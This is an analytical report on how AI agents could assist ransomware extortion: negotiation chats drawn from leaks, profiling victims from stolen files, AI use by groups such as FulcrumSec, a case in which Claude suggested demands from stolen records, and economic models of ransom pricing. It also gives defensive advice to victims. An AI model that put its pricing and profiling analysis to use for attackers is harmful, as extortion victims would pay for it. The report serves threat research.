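The LockBit demands ranged from a few thousand dollars to $2 million, and attackers often accepted much less than they first asked for. Techzine's *Leaked LockBit chats reveal how professional ransomware group operates* describes one demand falling from $120,000 to $40,000 and another from $80,000 to $50,000.

Training a model to write messages like those in the chats would be easy. Choosing the right message is harder, because attackers bluff and the transcripts rarely show what they were thinking. In one case that Hack and Wu reproduce, a gang asked for $13 million and the victim offered $350,000. The gang demanded ten times that offer, threatened to ignore the victim, and warned that the price would soon double. It then accepted $500,000, although its messages, taken literally, implied a minimum of $3.5 million.

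Deadlines can be equally misleading. Hack and Wu found that the gang in their second set almost always extended the timer while talks continued. A model trained on these chats could copy the threats and eventual concessions without learning the attacker's reasons for them, which may have included better prospects elsewhere that week or a need for cash. Only experiments can show how well models bargain when they have their own costs and limits.

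Even the outcome of a leaked negotiation can be uncertain. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports that the gang opened at $250,000 and received $190,000, but the analysts read those figures from blurry screenshots. Ransom-ISAC describes what is probably the same case, with an opening demand of $225,000, a final demand of $190,000 and a victim's offer of $15,000, but it reports no payment. It also lists an offer from the gang to settle everything for $100,000, which is hard to reconcile with a later demand for $190,000. A settlement at about $190,000 is plausible because Check Point Research found an apparent agreement to pay it, but the size of the discount is less certain.

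Gangs sometimes use what they know about one victim when bargaining with another. Check Point Research found that The Gentlemen used data stolen from a British software consultancy to attack a Turkish company. The gang then offered the Turkish company proof that the intrusion had come through the consultancy, and encouraged it to consider legal action. An agent would miss such opportunities if it handled each chat separately, but with access to all the gang's files it might find more of them than a person would.

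Some gangs also seem to use specialist negotiators. Cardiet argues that one of them, Tinker, worked for Conti, Black Basta and The Gentlemen in turn, but the link to The Gentlemen is weak. According to Ransom-ISAC, the name appears in the Gentlemen material in screenshots of 2023 chats from a server that other researchers attribute to Black Basta, and none of the nine accounts active in The Gentlemen's own chats is called Tinker. The screenshots show that The Gentlemen had obtained Black Basta's logs, but they don't establish that it had hired Tinker.

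### Exceptions that need authority

Some problems need a decision from someone who can waive the gang's usual rules. Russian-speaking gangs generally avoid Russian targets, because the state tolerates them only while they cause no trouble at home. LockBit's affiliates nevertheless attacked one Russian organisation and one other Russian-speaking victim. They referred both cases to the gang's administrator, who offered free decryption and blamed an infiltrator. The victims said the decryption tool they received didn't work.

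Black Basta reached a different decision in October 2023, after attacking a South Korean maker of car parts. Many of the affected computers allegedly belonged to the company's Russian office, but the members decided to go ahead. An agent can easily be given a rule against Russian victims, but it would be harder for it to decide whether the rule covers a foreign company's Russian office, and a mistake could draw police attention to the operator. The agent would also have to check any victim's claim to be Russian, since every victim would have a reason to claim this if it earned them a free key.

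Other exceptions are commercial. In one LockBit case, the attacker had broken into a hosting company and encrypted all its customers' data with the same key. LockBit couldn't sell to each victim separately as usual, because a key sold to one customer could have unlocked everyone's data. Some customers couldn't or wouldn't pay, and LockBit insisted that the hosting company cover the full amount. Another victim had been attacked by a different gang, RansomHub, and was puzzled to be dealing with LockBit. The affiliate explained that he had changed gangs and brought the victim's data with him. In The Gentlemen's negotiation, the victim's representative said that national law prohibited ransom payments, and the attacker suggested using a foreign branch to get around the ban.

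A capable model could suggest a response to any of these problems, but somebody has to accept the consequences, and an agent may not have permission to give away a key or abandon a case. Gangs also give their human negotiators different amounts of freedom. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) reports that affiliates of The Gentlemen control their own negotiations and wallets, while the administrator receives 10%. An agent under that arrangement would seldom need approval, although Check Point Research found that the administrator took part in some of the largest negotiations.

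Transcripts can also exaggerate the need for approval. In one of Hack and Wu's cases, an attacker who had demanded $1 million said his boss had approved $350,000 and would allow no further discount. He may have invented the boss to make the price look final, as salespeople have long done. LockBit's Russian cases are better evidence that approval mattered, because the administrator intervened in them.

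Exceptions appear to be rare, which would suit having agents run most of the chats and refer the exceptions to a person. An operator who wanted to run the whole business at grade 3 could instruct the agent to drop any case its rules didn't cover, and forgo the income from those cases. No published study counts exceptions, so the size of that loss is unknown. The method used by Castaño and colleagues was unlikely to find exceptions because it discarded messages in Russian and the less common transitions.

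### Who and what the logs leave out

If a chat began before the database's records start, the earliest price in the log may already be discounted, which would make the total reduction look too small. Chats still in progress at the time of the leak are missing their endings. Both gaps make it risky to use the logs to judge how long a negotiation takes.

Many victims never reply, which matters most when estimating how often negotiation succeeds. Hack and Wu's second set contains 30 negotiations, but their payment rate of about 14% is based on 105 victims, of whom 15 paid. If the 30 negotiations came from those 105 victims, and all the payers negotiated, half of the victims who negotiated paid. An AI negotiator tested only on victims who reply would therefore look far more profitable than one that had to deal with every victim. The logs also contain little evidence about how to get a silent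 victim to respond, which may be the most valuable part of the job.

Settled cases are easier to find and more interesting to study. Proteus Cyber's *Haggling With Hackers* covers 50 transcripts, selected because each included a payment or an attempt to negotiate. Victims in that sample brought the demand down to an average of 52.7% of the original. NordStellar's *Breaking down ransomware negotiations* gives a median discount of 57%, but only for successful settlements. These figures show how far the price falls when there is a deal, but they are little help in predicting what an attack will earn. If a gang demands $100,000 from every victim, settles for half, and gets paid by one victim in seven, it earns about $7,000 per victim before costs.

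The same selection affects estimates of the work involved. NordStellar counts an average of 47 messages per negotiation, while the LockBit chats average about 21, partly because the LockBit figure includes victims who never wrote back. Using the higher average would overestimate the labour an operator could save by replacing human negotiators, since they spend almost no time on victims who don't reply.

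Some visitors to these chats are neither attackers nor victims. Castaño and colleagues noticed repeated visits to many of the LockBit chats over long periods, which suggests that researchers were watching for new messages. A visit to a chat is therefore poor evidence that a victim was anxious or about to pay. Hack and Wu found several negotiations in which outsiders entered the chat and interfered. Leaving out the victims' messages does not completely solve this problem, because the attacker may have been replying to an intruder.

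Specialists write many of the messages that appear to come from victims. *Showing the Receipts*, a 2024 study of ransom payments, reports that most victims use a professional negotiator, who also makes the payment. The study builds on earlier research that used 666 cryptocurrency addresses from the Conti leak and linked more than 70% of the payments it studied to one cluster of Bitcoin addresses. *Showing the Receipts* attributes that cluster to a presumed negotiator, so a single company may have spoken for most of the victims who paid Conti. This weakens any conclusion about how frightened managers behave, because a victim's story about a slow board or an empty bank account may be a professional's standard tactic. The logs are better evidence of what an AI would face when negotiating with professionals than of how it would fare against a small-business owner negotiating alone.

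Leakers decide what everyone else can see, and different analysts may receive different files. Check Point Research obtained about 44 megabytes of The Gentlemen's data, while a screenshot from the seller showed more than 16 gigabytes. Check Point also describes conversations from channels that Ransom-ISAC lists as missing from the leak. Ransom-ISAC considers the material mostly authentic but can't rule out that someone removed or inserted messages. Written chats also leave out telephone calls. Screenshots in the same leak show a forum user recruiting English speakers to call American companies, although Ransom-ISAC could not confirm that the user worked for The Gentlemen. If gangs apply much of their pressure by phone, an agent that can only write would do less of the negotiator's job than the chats suggest.

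## Profiling victims from stolen data

Human gangs already profile their victims before they bargain, and their methods are the baseline for judging what AI adds.

### How human gangs profile victims

Most profiles start with a business database. According to GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), attackers commonly base the ransom on market data from sites such as Crunchbase and ZoomInfo. Leaked chats show that the gang The Gentlemen picked targets on commercial intelligence platforms, according to the security company Gurucul. LevelBlue's *A Closer Look at The Gentlemen’s Alleged Leak* describes the gang's control panel for affiliates, which reportedly includes an estimate of each victim's revenue.

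Revenue is a crude guide to choosing a target. In the chats that KELA read, a member called Wick told a colleague that a utility earning $20 million could be a better target than a manufacturer earning $200 million, if stopping its work would create more pressure.

Attackers also read the files they steal. Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit affiliates had several times pointed victims to their own insurance contracts and told them that the policy could cover the cost. One affiliate cited a victim's bank statements and balance. Attackers don't need AI to find such files. The Gentlemen's tools, as listed by Check Point Research, include a program that searches shared folders for sensitive text, and a search for the word "insurance" will find many policies.

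The Gentlemen gang considered using AI to sort stolen data. A member called Protagor suggested renting computing power and running Qwen, an open-weight model, over hundreds of gigabytes of victims' files, partly to find more ways into the victims' networks. He admitted, "I have no idea how to do that", and Check Point Research saw no sign that anyone had done it. The gang's chats end in April 2026, so it was apparently still sorting stolen files without AI that spring.

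### FulcrumSec

GuidePoint Security watched a gang called FulcrumSec explain a victim's own databases to the victim. The group appeared in autumn 2025 and practises data-only extortion, usually after finding passwords or access keys that a company has left exposed in its cloud services. In this case, it traced one customer through dozens of tables in a large production database and described how it had reversed the weak masking on some identity numbers.

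The analysis supported a firm demand. A victim can dispute a price based on a website's revenue estimate, but FulcrumSec used the contents of the database to justify its demand. GuidePoint Security judges that the group had little reason to change the amount, but does not report whether the victim paid.

GuidePoint Security's inference that a language model did the analysis rests on the database's complexity, the short time available and the group's precise English, all of which have other explanations.

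The database may have been easier to understand than it looked. In GuidePoint Security's re-creation of the message, the group tells the victim that a single key joins nearly every table. An experienced database engineer could have found such a key without AI.

The group may also have had time to analyse the data before the negotiation began. According to BushidoToken's *UK Cybercrime Journal* (2026), FulcrumSec claimed that it breached Arup, a British engineering company, in September 2025 and waited until April 2026 to contact it because the data took so long to analyse. If the group treated GuidePoint Security's victim the same way, it had finished most of the analysis before the first message.

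The English is the weakest of the three clues. GuidePoint Security's own profile of the group notes British spelling and Western cultural references, which suggest that some members may be English speakers who would not need a model to write clearly.

Other evidence still makes it likely that FulcrumSec uses AI on stolen files. The group has said so more than once. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports its claim that it used a stolen access key to have ChatGPT summarise data from the technology company Avnet, at Avnet's expense. The group has a reason to boast, since victims may be more afraid if they believe a machine has read every file. But the incident-response company Arete has also observed AI-assisted analysis by FulcrumSec and two other gangs, INC Ransom and Settra. Arete's *Threat Actors Attempting to Sell Data While Extorting Victims* adds a newcomer,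 Zawoo Team, because its leak site carries detailed, highly structured assessments of victims, although a template could also produce those.

An attacker's own records would be better evidence. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found the messages on seven exposed servers, alongside stolen logins and 46 builds of encryption software. Messages like these can show which files an attacker gave to a model and whether a person corrected the answer. The evidence on FulcrumSec, which consists of its own statements and the appearance of its work, fits grade 1 or 2 for profiling.

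### The Novo Nordisk demand

FulcrumSec's best-known target is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. In June 2026 the group said it had demanded $25 million from the company. *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Confirms Security Incident After $25M Hacker Demand* (Jungco, 2026) and *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid* (DataBreaches.Net) both report that the company confirmed a break-in but very little else.

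| Subject | Novo Nordisk's account | FulcrumSec's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Someone entered a limited number of internal systems | The group was inside for about two and a half months |
| Clinical trials | The breach exposed coded health data without names | The data covers about 11,500 participants |
| Amount taken | No figure | 1.3 terabytes, in 700,717 files |
| Research | Not confirmed | Five undisclosed drug programmes and private AI models |
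| Use of AI | Not confirmed | A team of AI agents analysed the stolen models |
| Commercial value | Not confirmed | The data could save competitors three to five years |

The theft was probably substantial. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Thomas Willkan, a researcher who follows the group closely, calling its claims "usually quite legit". After Novo Nordisk refused to pay, the group released 264 gigabytes of what it said was the company's data. Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* describes a second release that allegedly contains 30 AI models and 70 datasets.

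The claim about competitors is much harder to believe. To support it, the agents would have had to judge which drug programmes were likely to succeed and how far behind each competitor was. The data's value also depends on finding a company willing to take the legal risk of using stolen research. Novo Nordisk's own scientists could assess the claim far better than the group, and the company declined to pay.

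### DragonForce's lawyers

DragonForce, a ransomware service, has told victims and prospective affiliates that it has lawyers on staff. The claim implies that the gang understands a victim's reporting duties and the lawsuits a leak could bring. GuidePoint Security considers the claim almost certainly false and thinks the "lawyer" is a language model.

That is plausible, but there is less public evidence for it than for FulcrumSec. GuidePoint Security has seen DragonForce bring language models into its operations, but GuidePoint's argument about the lawyer is mainly that a criminal gang could hardly employ experts in international data law, while a model can easily sound like one. A gang can also claim to have lawyers without using any software. The Gentlemen's administrator drafted a letter threatening a British software consultancy with the consequences of breaking European privacy law,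 and Check Point Research does not attribute the letter to AI.

A model would make more difference if the victim's lawyer disputed the criminal's legal claims, because a criminal who was bluffing about the law would soon be unable to answer without help. GuidePoint Security describes no such exchange.

Victims with a lawyer can quickly check legal threats, including claims about reporting deadlines. American banks must notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred, and listed companies must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A lawyer who handles breaches would notice a threat that got these deadlines wrong, but a small firm with no lawyer might not. Invented legal expertise is therefore probably most effective against the victims least able to pay a large ransom.

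### Poor English as a clue to origin

Investigators used to treat clumsy English as a rough sign of where an attacker came from. Even machine translation left recognisable traces. GuidePoint Security reports that language models have weakened or removed this clue, which makes attacks harder to attribute.

Fluent English has also become ambiguous evidence of a writer's background. FulcrumSec's British spelling could come from a British member or from an instruction to a model. Investigators lose only a little information, since poor English could suggest that the writer was not a native speaker but could not identify the gang. A gang's recurring claims may last longer than its grammatical habits. FulcrumSec repeatedly calls breaches the worst it has ever seen, and such repetition can help link messages even if a model has polished them.

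### What AI could improve

Agents would most likely help attackers by saving time. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the 700,717 files that FulcrumSec claims to have taken from Novo Nordisk, reading them would take about 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. Agents working in parallel could finish far sooner. Victims also find this work slow. According to BushidoToken, an English hospital trust disclosed in June 2026 that attackers had taken more than 32,000 patient records from Synnovis, a supplier of medical tests. Working out which information belonged to which patient had taken over a year.

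Both figures overstate what an extortionist would save. The hospital trust needed the right answer for every patient, while an attacker needs only enough alarming documents to support a threat, and a keyword search may find those in an afternoon. The Arup case is also evidence against large savings. FulcrumSec claimed to have taken about 2.7 terabytes and still spent more than half a year on the data, although it may have spent some of that time on other victims. No published study has compared how long attackers take to work through the same files with and without AI.

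There is less evidence that AI improves estimates of what a victim can pay. LockBit's affiliates found insurance policies and bank balances with no known help from AI. In the GTG-2002 case, Claude used stolen financial records to suggest demands, but there is no record of payments to show whether its estimates were good. After more than half a year with Arup's files, FulcrumSec still justified its demand by comparing it with the company's annual revenue and a loss reported in the news. It told Arup that the demand was less than 1% of that revenue, and less than the company had lost in 2024 to fraudsters who used a faked video call.

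The best evidence is for the use of stolen data to make threats more credible. The victim in GuidePoint Security's case received a detailed explanation of how criminals could use its data. FulcrumSec's public post about Arup named clients such as Disney and described files on HS2, a British high-speed railway, including the locations of 48 archaeological sites. Such detail shows that the attacker has read the files, and it brings in outsiders who may also put pressure on the victim. FulcrumSec also prepares reports for journalists and researchers. After the Avnet breach, it sent one to vx-underground, an X account that covers malware. The account's author remarked that the group had done "every bit of research and write up for me".

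A more credible threat does not necessarily bring in more money. Novo Nordisk refused to pay, Arup ended up on the leak site, and Waqas (2026), in *FulcrumSec Leaks Manchester Airports Group Customer and Booking Data*, reports that FulcrumSec published the airport operator's data after claiming the operator had rejected a demand. These cases make the method look less effective than it is, because most gangs offer to keep victims who pay off their leak sites. Uren writes that FulcrumSec sometimes gets paid. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare payment rates between similar victims who received detailed threats and those who received generic ones.

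### How profiles go wrong, and how a victim can tell

A profile can be wrong because a record is old or because the attacker has misread it. An insurance policy may have lapsed, and a large bank balance may be needed for next week's wages. Breach House's *Arup Group* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks leak sites, wrongly gives the multinational's size as 51–100 employees. An extortionist who trusted that number would ask for far too little. AI makes more of these mistakes because it reads more. A model that misread one file in a hundred would misread about 7,000 of Novo Nordisk's.

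A victim can detect these errors by tracing each figure in the demand to the document it came from. A number that matches an old budget, a draft or a subsidiary's accounts suggests that the attacker has misunderstood the company's finances. Tracing the figures also helps to show which files the attacker has.

Invented findings, like the backup that JADEPUFFER's agent apparently made up, are more dangerous. A model that summarises thousands of files could describe a document that does not exist, or join two databases wrongly and attach one customer's name to another's bank account. The victim can ask the attacker for the specific file, compare it with the original and repeat the join on its own systems. It should also check its network records for signs that the data was copied out. One false finding does not prove that the attacker has nothing, because the same message may contain real ones.

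Decoy documents that alert their owner when someone opens them can also help. BushidoToken suggests that Arup could have placed some among its sensitive files, which might have revealed the theft months earlier. Software that extracts text in bulk might never set off the alert. But if a decoy contained a false figure, such as an invented insurance limit, and the demand repeated it, the victim would know that the attacker had relied on the file without checking it.

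An accurate profile can still have little effect, because the victim already knows more than the attacker. Novo Nordisk had told the public about the exposed trial data by 11 June, two days before FulcrumSec contacted DataBreaches.Net, so the group could no longer charge for keeping that part secret. Manchester Airports Group announced in August 2026 that its breach affected about 8.7 million customers, most of whom had lost only an email address, according to ThaiCERT's *FulcrumSec Claims Theft of Manchester Airports Group Data* (2026). A company that knows this can give less weight to a threat based on the number of customers. A threat to reveal something that the victim has already disclosed, or that its staff know to be worthless, is a sign of such a profile.

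In the first days after a theft, however, the attacker may know more than the victim. The British consultancy that The Gentlemen threatened said publicly that the attackers had reached only "typical business data". But the gang's draft letter listed login secrets and details of customers' systems, and its members used one of the stolen documents against a Turkish client. An attacker with AI could widen this gap in knowledge by reading the files in days, while the victim is still working out what it has lost. GuidePoint Security advises organisations to learn what data they hold before an attack, which would let them check a gang's claims during the negotiation.

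## Setting the demand

After profiling a victim, an attacker still has to decide how much to demand. Economic models can set an upper limit on what better pricing would earn. That limit is high because the models tend to assume attackers have knowledge that no real gang has.

### One price or many

Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, reduce each victim to one number, its willingness to pay. The number combines what the files are worth to the victim, how far it trusts the criminals to return them and how much it dislikes paying criminals. A person with valuable files and no trust in the attacker may have a willingness to pay of zero. An operation's profit is then

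Π = Σ (pᵢ − c) · 1ᵢ − F

where pᵢ is the price for victim i, c is the cost of handling a payment and F is the fixed cost of the operation. The term 1ᵢ equals 1 if the price is no higher than the victim's willingness to pay, and 0 otherwise.

An attacker that can't tell its victims apart has to charge them all the same price. Early ransomware came close to doing this. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) lists 3,730 payments to the CryptoWall ransomware in 2014 and 2015 at six prices, from $200 to $1,400. Three were higher prices for victims who had missed a deadline.

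Price discrimination means charging different customers different prices for the same thing. A seller can set a personal price for each customer, set one price for each type of customer, or let customers choose from a menu. Extortionists have tried all three. The ransomware program Shade spied on its victims' finances to set a personal price. Hack and Wu found that both gangs in their data priced by type of victim, while a Chinese group charged less per computer to victims who needed many unlocked. Some gangs sell the decryption key, the deletion of stolen data and a report on the victim's security separately.

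Suppose that three victims would pay at most $100,000, $200,000 and $600,000. The table gives the attacker's income in thousands of dollars, ignoring costs.

| Pricing | Victim worth 100 | Victim worth 200 | Victim worth 600 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| One price of 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| One price of 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 200 for the two smaller victims, 600 for the largest | 0 | 200 | 600 | 800 |
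| A perfect price for each | 100 | 200 | 600 | 900 |

If a gang demands the same amount from all three victims, it earns the most by asking for 600, even though two of them then refuse. So a low payment rate is not a sign that a gang sets its demands badly. Knowing exactly how much each victim would pay raises its income by 50%, to 900. Knowing only which victims are large and which are small raises it to 800, which achieves two-thirds of the possible gain.

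The 50% depends on the numbers chosen, and a wider spread between victims would make it larger. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues asked 149 people at a university open day in Kent how much they valued the files on their own computers. The most profitable single ransom was about £950. Only a tenth of them would have paid it, giving an income of £99 per victim. The average valuation was £547, so an attacker that could charge each person their exact valuation would earn over five times as much. A few very high answers account for some of the difference. On the smoothed curve the researchers fitted to the answers, charging each person their valuation would earn about £306 per victim, roughly three times the single-price income.

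Survey respondents, whose average age was 24, were considering a hypothetical loss, so their answers are weak evidence about companies. But the answers show that a gang charging everyone the same amount could in principle multiply its income by charging each victim the most they would pay.

### When the estimate is wrong

To price perfectly, the attacker must know exactly what each victim would pay. Suppose instead that each final demand in the example is 25% too high or 25% too low, with equal chance. Demands that are too high fail, and the others bring in three-quarters of what the victim would have paid. Expected income is ½ × 0.75 × 900 = 337.5, a little over half of what the single price earns. The single price is also a best case, since the attacker has to know that 600 is the right figure.

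An attacker that knew how large its errors were could lower its demands to allow for them. If it cut every demand in the example by the same proportion, it could earn at most 720, so its advantage over the single price would fall from 50% to 20%.

Attackers can also collect some income from failed demands by accepting counteroffers. If every overcharged victim offered the most it would pay, and the attacker accepted, expected income would reach 787.5. Few victims would reveal that amount. To match the income from charging every victim 600, the attacker would have to collect about 58% of what the overcharged victims were willing to pay.

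But counteroffers also help a gang that sets its demands crudely. If it asks all three victims for 600, the two smaller ones can reply with what they can afford. The gang can then learn what victims will pay without opening any stolen files, so better profiling adds less than the table suggests.

### Models of the bargaining

The standard model of bargaining is the alternating-offers game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. The attacker names a price, and the victim accepts it or makes a counteroffer. The attacker accepts that or names a new price, and so on. Delay costs each side something, which the model expresses as a discount factor. If a side's factor is 0.9 per week, it values a dollar next week at 90 cents today. When both sides know the victim's willingness to pay, v, the attacker's opening price is

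p = c + (v − c) × (1 − δB) / (1 − δA δB)

where δA is the attacker's discount factor and δB the victim's.

Leaving aside the attacker's costs, a victim that would pay up to $600,000 and has a discount factor of 0.9 would face a demand of about $316,000 from an attacker with the same factor. A more patient attacker, with a factor of 0.99, would ask for about $550,000. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues expect attackers to be patient because they have other victims to work on, and conclude that victims can gain almost nothing by bargaining.

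The discount factor depends partly on the operator's need for cash and the risk that police seize the servers. An agent changes neither, so it may not make the attacker more patient, even if it costs little to leave running. In *Ransomware*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022) report that, in the Dutch police's experience, attackers want their money quickly and have reason to avoid long negotiations.

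The model assumes that both sides know everything that matters, so it predicts agreement on the first offer. Real chats don't follow this pattern. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 237 published transcripts from 23 gangs. Nobody paid in the 43 chats that had ten messages or fewer. In chats of more than 100 messages, 86% of victims got a discount, and the typical discount was about two-thirds.

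#### Should a gang refuse to bargain?

Under the theory, an attacker who doesn't know what a victim would pay should charge a fixed price. A gang that gives one victim a discount teaches later victims to hold out for the same, so Hernandez-Castro and colleagues argued that it should set a good price and never change it. They cited a small test by the security company F-Secure, in which an employee told four gangs that their price was too high. Cerber refused to lower its price, while the other three cut theirs by 17% to 67%. The economists predicted that Cerber's approach would earn more and that other gangs would adopt it.

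Contrary to the prediction, the later *Pricing Paradox* transcripts show that bargaining survived among successful gangs. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22% to 41%, and between 31% and 35% of their victims paid. LockBit gave an average discount of 7.7%, and 6.7% of its victims paid. This is weak evidence that discounts raise income, because LockBit's rate comes from only three payments in 45 chats and its victims may have differed in other ways.

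#### A game with one counteroffer

*Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that the attacker knows how much the victim is willing to pay. In its game, the attacker pays to estimate what the data is worth and makes one demand. The victim makes one counteroffer, and the negotiation ends when the attacker accepts or rejects it. The chance of rejection is 1 − (*C*/*R*)ᵃ, where *C* is the counteroffer, *R* is the demand and *a* measures the attacker's aggression. The attacker also pays to make its decryption tool reliable, because victims offer less for a tool that may fail.

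With perfect information, the attacker would demand exactly what the victim would pay and never need to negotiate. Because its estimate can be wrong, the attacker benefits from accepting some lower offers. At the best settings Ryan and colleagues found, the attacker's profit is 0.304 of the data's average value, after spending 0.104 on the estimate. Halving that spending reduces profit to 0.283, and doubling it reduces profit to 0.267.

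Profit changes little in these tests because the change in spending partly offsets the change in accuracy. AI could change this by making accurate estimates cheap. In the same model, an equally accurate but free estimate would raise profit by about a third, to 0.408. A free estimate with no error would nearly double it, to 0.584, even if the attacker changed nothing else.

The increase of a third assumes that gangs spend a tenth of the data's value on research. Gangs that look up a victim's revenue in a business database spend very little, so AI could save them very little. The near-doubling would require AI to estimate without error what the data was worth to each victim.

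Attackers in the game are also far too quick to end talks. At the best level of aggression, an offer of half the demand would end the talks 96% of the time, and at half that aggression, 80% of the time. Real gangs often settle for about half the demand, and the gang that demanded $13 million kept talking after an offer of $350,000. Ryan and colleagues say their version of the negotiation should not be taken literally.

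#### Losses that grow with time

*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models a victim whose losses build up while its systems are down. This weakens the attacker's position over time, because a decryption key can't undo downtime that has already happened. If a company would lose $10,000 a day for 60 days, the key could save it $600,000 at the start but only $400,000 after 20 days.

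The model assumes that each round of offers takes a fixed time, that the attacker always supplies a working key, and, in its main version, that each side knows the other's limit. The two sides should then agree at once. If the attacker would accept almost anything rather than leave with nothing, and each round costs the victim only a small part of its total loss, the price is about half of that total, or about $300,000 for the company in this example. The patient attacker in the alternating-offers game got $550,000 from a victim with the same amount at stake, so the theoretical price depends heavily on the assumptions about delay.

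Zhang and colleagues also consider a loss that stays fixed over time, which is closer to data-only extortion. The price is then halfway between the most the victim would pay and the least the attacker would accept.

The logs support part of this model. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* found that negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment, which is what we would expect if a key loses value over time. But the model can't explain why negotiations last so long. The obvious reason is that neither side knows the other's limit. Zhang and colleagues designed a program for that situation, in which both sides would secretly enter their limits and the software would calculate a price. It assumes that each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere within the same known range, which is unrealistic when victims include both small shops and multinationals.

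### What predicts demands and payments

Three studies led by Tom Meurs, who later joined the Dutch police, provide most of the evidence from real cases. They cover many of the same attacks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

- The 2022 study began with 453 police reports from January 2019 to July 2022 and analysed 353 attacks on organisations.
- Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Economics*, added cases from an incident-response company and ran their main analysis on 382 attacks.
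- The 2025 study used 481 attacks from those two sources, as well as the 237 transcripts.

#### Who pays

Working backups matter more than anything the attacker controls.

| State of the victim's backups | Share who paid, 2022 study | Share who paid, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| No backups | 28% | 27% |
| Backups lost in the attack | 48% | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 16% | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 6% | 11% |

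Victims who lost their backups paid more often than those who had never made any, probably because organisations with valuable data are more likely to back it up. Of the victims who hired the incident-response company, 52% paid, compared with 21% of those who went only to the police, but companies tend to hire specialists when the damage is serious.

None of the three studies found that a victim's revenue predicted whether it paid. The 2023 and 2025 studies found that insurance didn't predict payment either, after adjusting for other differences between victims.

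#### How much they pay

In *Ransomware Economics*, 121 of 430 victims paid. The average payment was €431,002 but the median was only €35,000, so a few very large ransoms made up most of the money. Meurs and colleagues used a hurdle model, which estimates first whether a victim pays and then how much. Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable victims without it. Payments were about 4.4 times as large when the attacker had stolen data, according to the model's coefficients, although the paper's summary gives 5.5.

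Payments rose much more slowly than revenue. The text reports a 0.12% increase in the ransom for each 1% increase in revenue, but the coefficient it cites is 0.39. If both figures are read as percentages, a company with ten times the revenue paid 1.3 or 2.5 times as much, depending on which figure is used.

None of this proves that insurance or data theft caused the higher payments. Insured companies may depend more on their computers, and attackers may try harder to steal data from victims they expect to pay well.

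#### What gangs charge for

Demands vary with many of the same characteristics as payments. Meurs and colleagues found in 2022 that data theft, insurance, revenue and industry all helped to predict the opening demand. So did the use of a ransomware service and how the gang communicated. The median demand was about €21,000 when the gang used a private chat site and €3,500 when it used other channels. They did not report how much each factor changed the demand. More than half the cases had no recorded demand and 65% had no record of whether data was stolen, so they estimated the missing values statistically.

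Gangs differ enormously in how much they demand. Conti demanded an average of about €6.6 million from victims with an average revenue of €437 million. A gang called eCh0raix, which attacks storage devices and states a fixed price in its ransom note, demanded an average of €750 from victims with an average revenue of €1.3 million.

Gangs also adjust their discounts to the victim. Among victims who got a discount in the 2025 study, larger victims and insured victims got smaller ones. This is what a seller would do if it thought a customer could afford the full price.

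Hack and Wu's data doesn't support their conclusion that the gangs they studied knew what a victim would pay before talks began. Smaller companies did typically pay about five times as large a share of their revenue as medium-sized ones. But among companies with revenue under $100 million, the share varied more than seventyfold. Most victims in that set paid nothing. Some would have refused any price, but a gang that knew every victim's limit should have been able to get a payment from all the others.

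#### Does the price decide the outcome?

In the 2025 study, higher opening demands went with fewer payments when the researchers compared similar transcripts. Without that adjustment, victims paid more often after a high opening demand and a large discount than after a low fixed price. Meurs and colleagues explain this by selection. Gangs negotiate with victims who look valuable, and the victims who answer are those with a reason to pay, so the cases that reach a discount were already the most likely to end in payment. Higher demands also went with fewer payments in the police and company cases, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

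Gangs therefore probably lose some payments because of price, and better estimates could recover a few of them. Fine-tuning the size of discounts looks less useful. Victims who were offered a discount were more likely to pay, but its size made no clear difference.

The number of messages was the strongest predictor of payment in the transcripts. In chats of 11 to 25 messages, 4.5% of victims paid, compared with 45.5% in those of more than 100. But deciding to pay itself adds messages, because the victim then has to discuss price, proof and payment, so the correlation doesn't show that a tireless AI negotiator would collect more simply by keeping victims talking. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 5.5 to about 500.

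### How much is left for AI

Established gangs already charge different victims different prices, which is the most profitable improvement over a single price. They base their demands on revenue, insurance and stolen data, and bargaining corrects some of their mistakes. In the three-victim example, a gang that can tell large victims from small ones earns 800 of a possible 900, so perfect knowledge would add only 12.5%. In the game with one counteroffer, AI could nearly double earnings, but only if it removed all error at no cost. For a gang that already varies its prices, a gain of a few tens of per cent is a more believable upper limit, and nobody has shown that AI achieves even that.

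Better pricing also can't turn most refusals into payments, because a lower demand would work only on victims who were willing to pay something. About three-quarters of the organisations in the Dutch data did not pay, and many of them had working backups.

AI could make a bigger proportional difference to gangs' earnings when ransoms are small. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues dismissed Shade's spying as too slow to use on many victims, and gangs set fixed prices when a ransom is too small to justify a person's time. An agent could study these victims and bargain with them at very little cost. If that tripled what eCh0raix earned, as perfect pricing would have done in the Kent survey, a typical €750 ransom would be worth about €2,250 to the gang. A gang would need nearly 3,000 ransoms of that size to equal one payment of Conti's average demand.

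## Negotiating and collecting payment without a human

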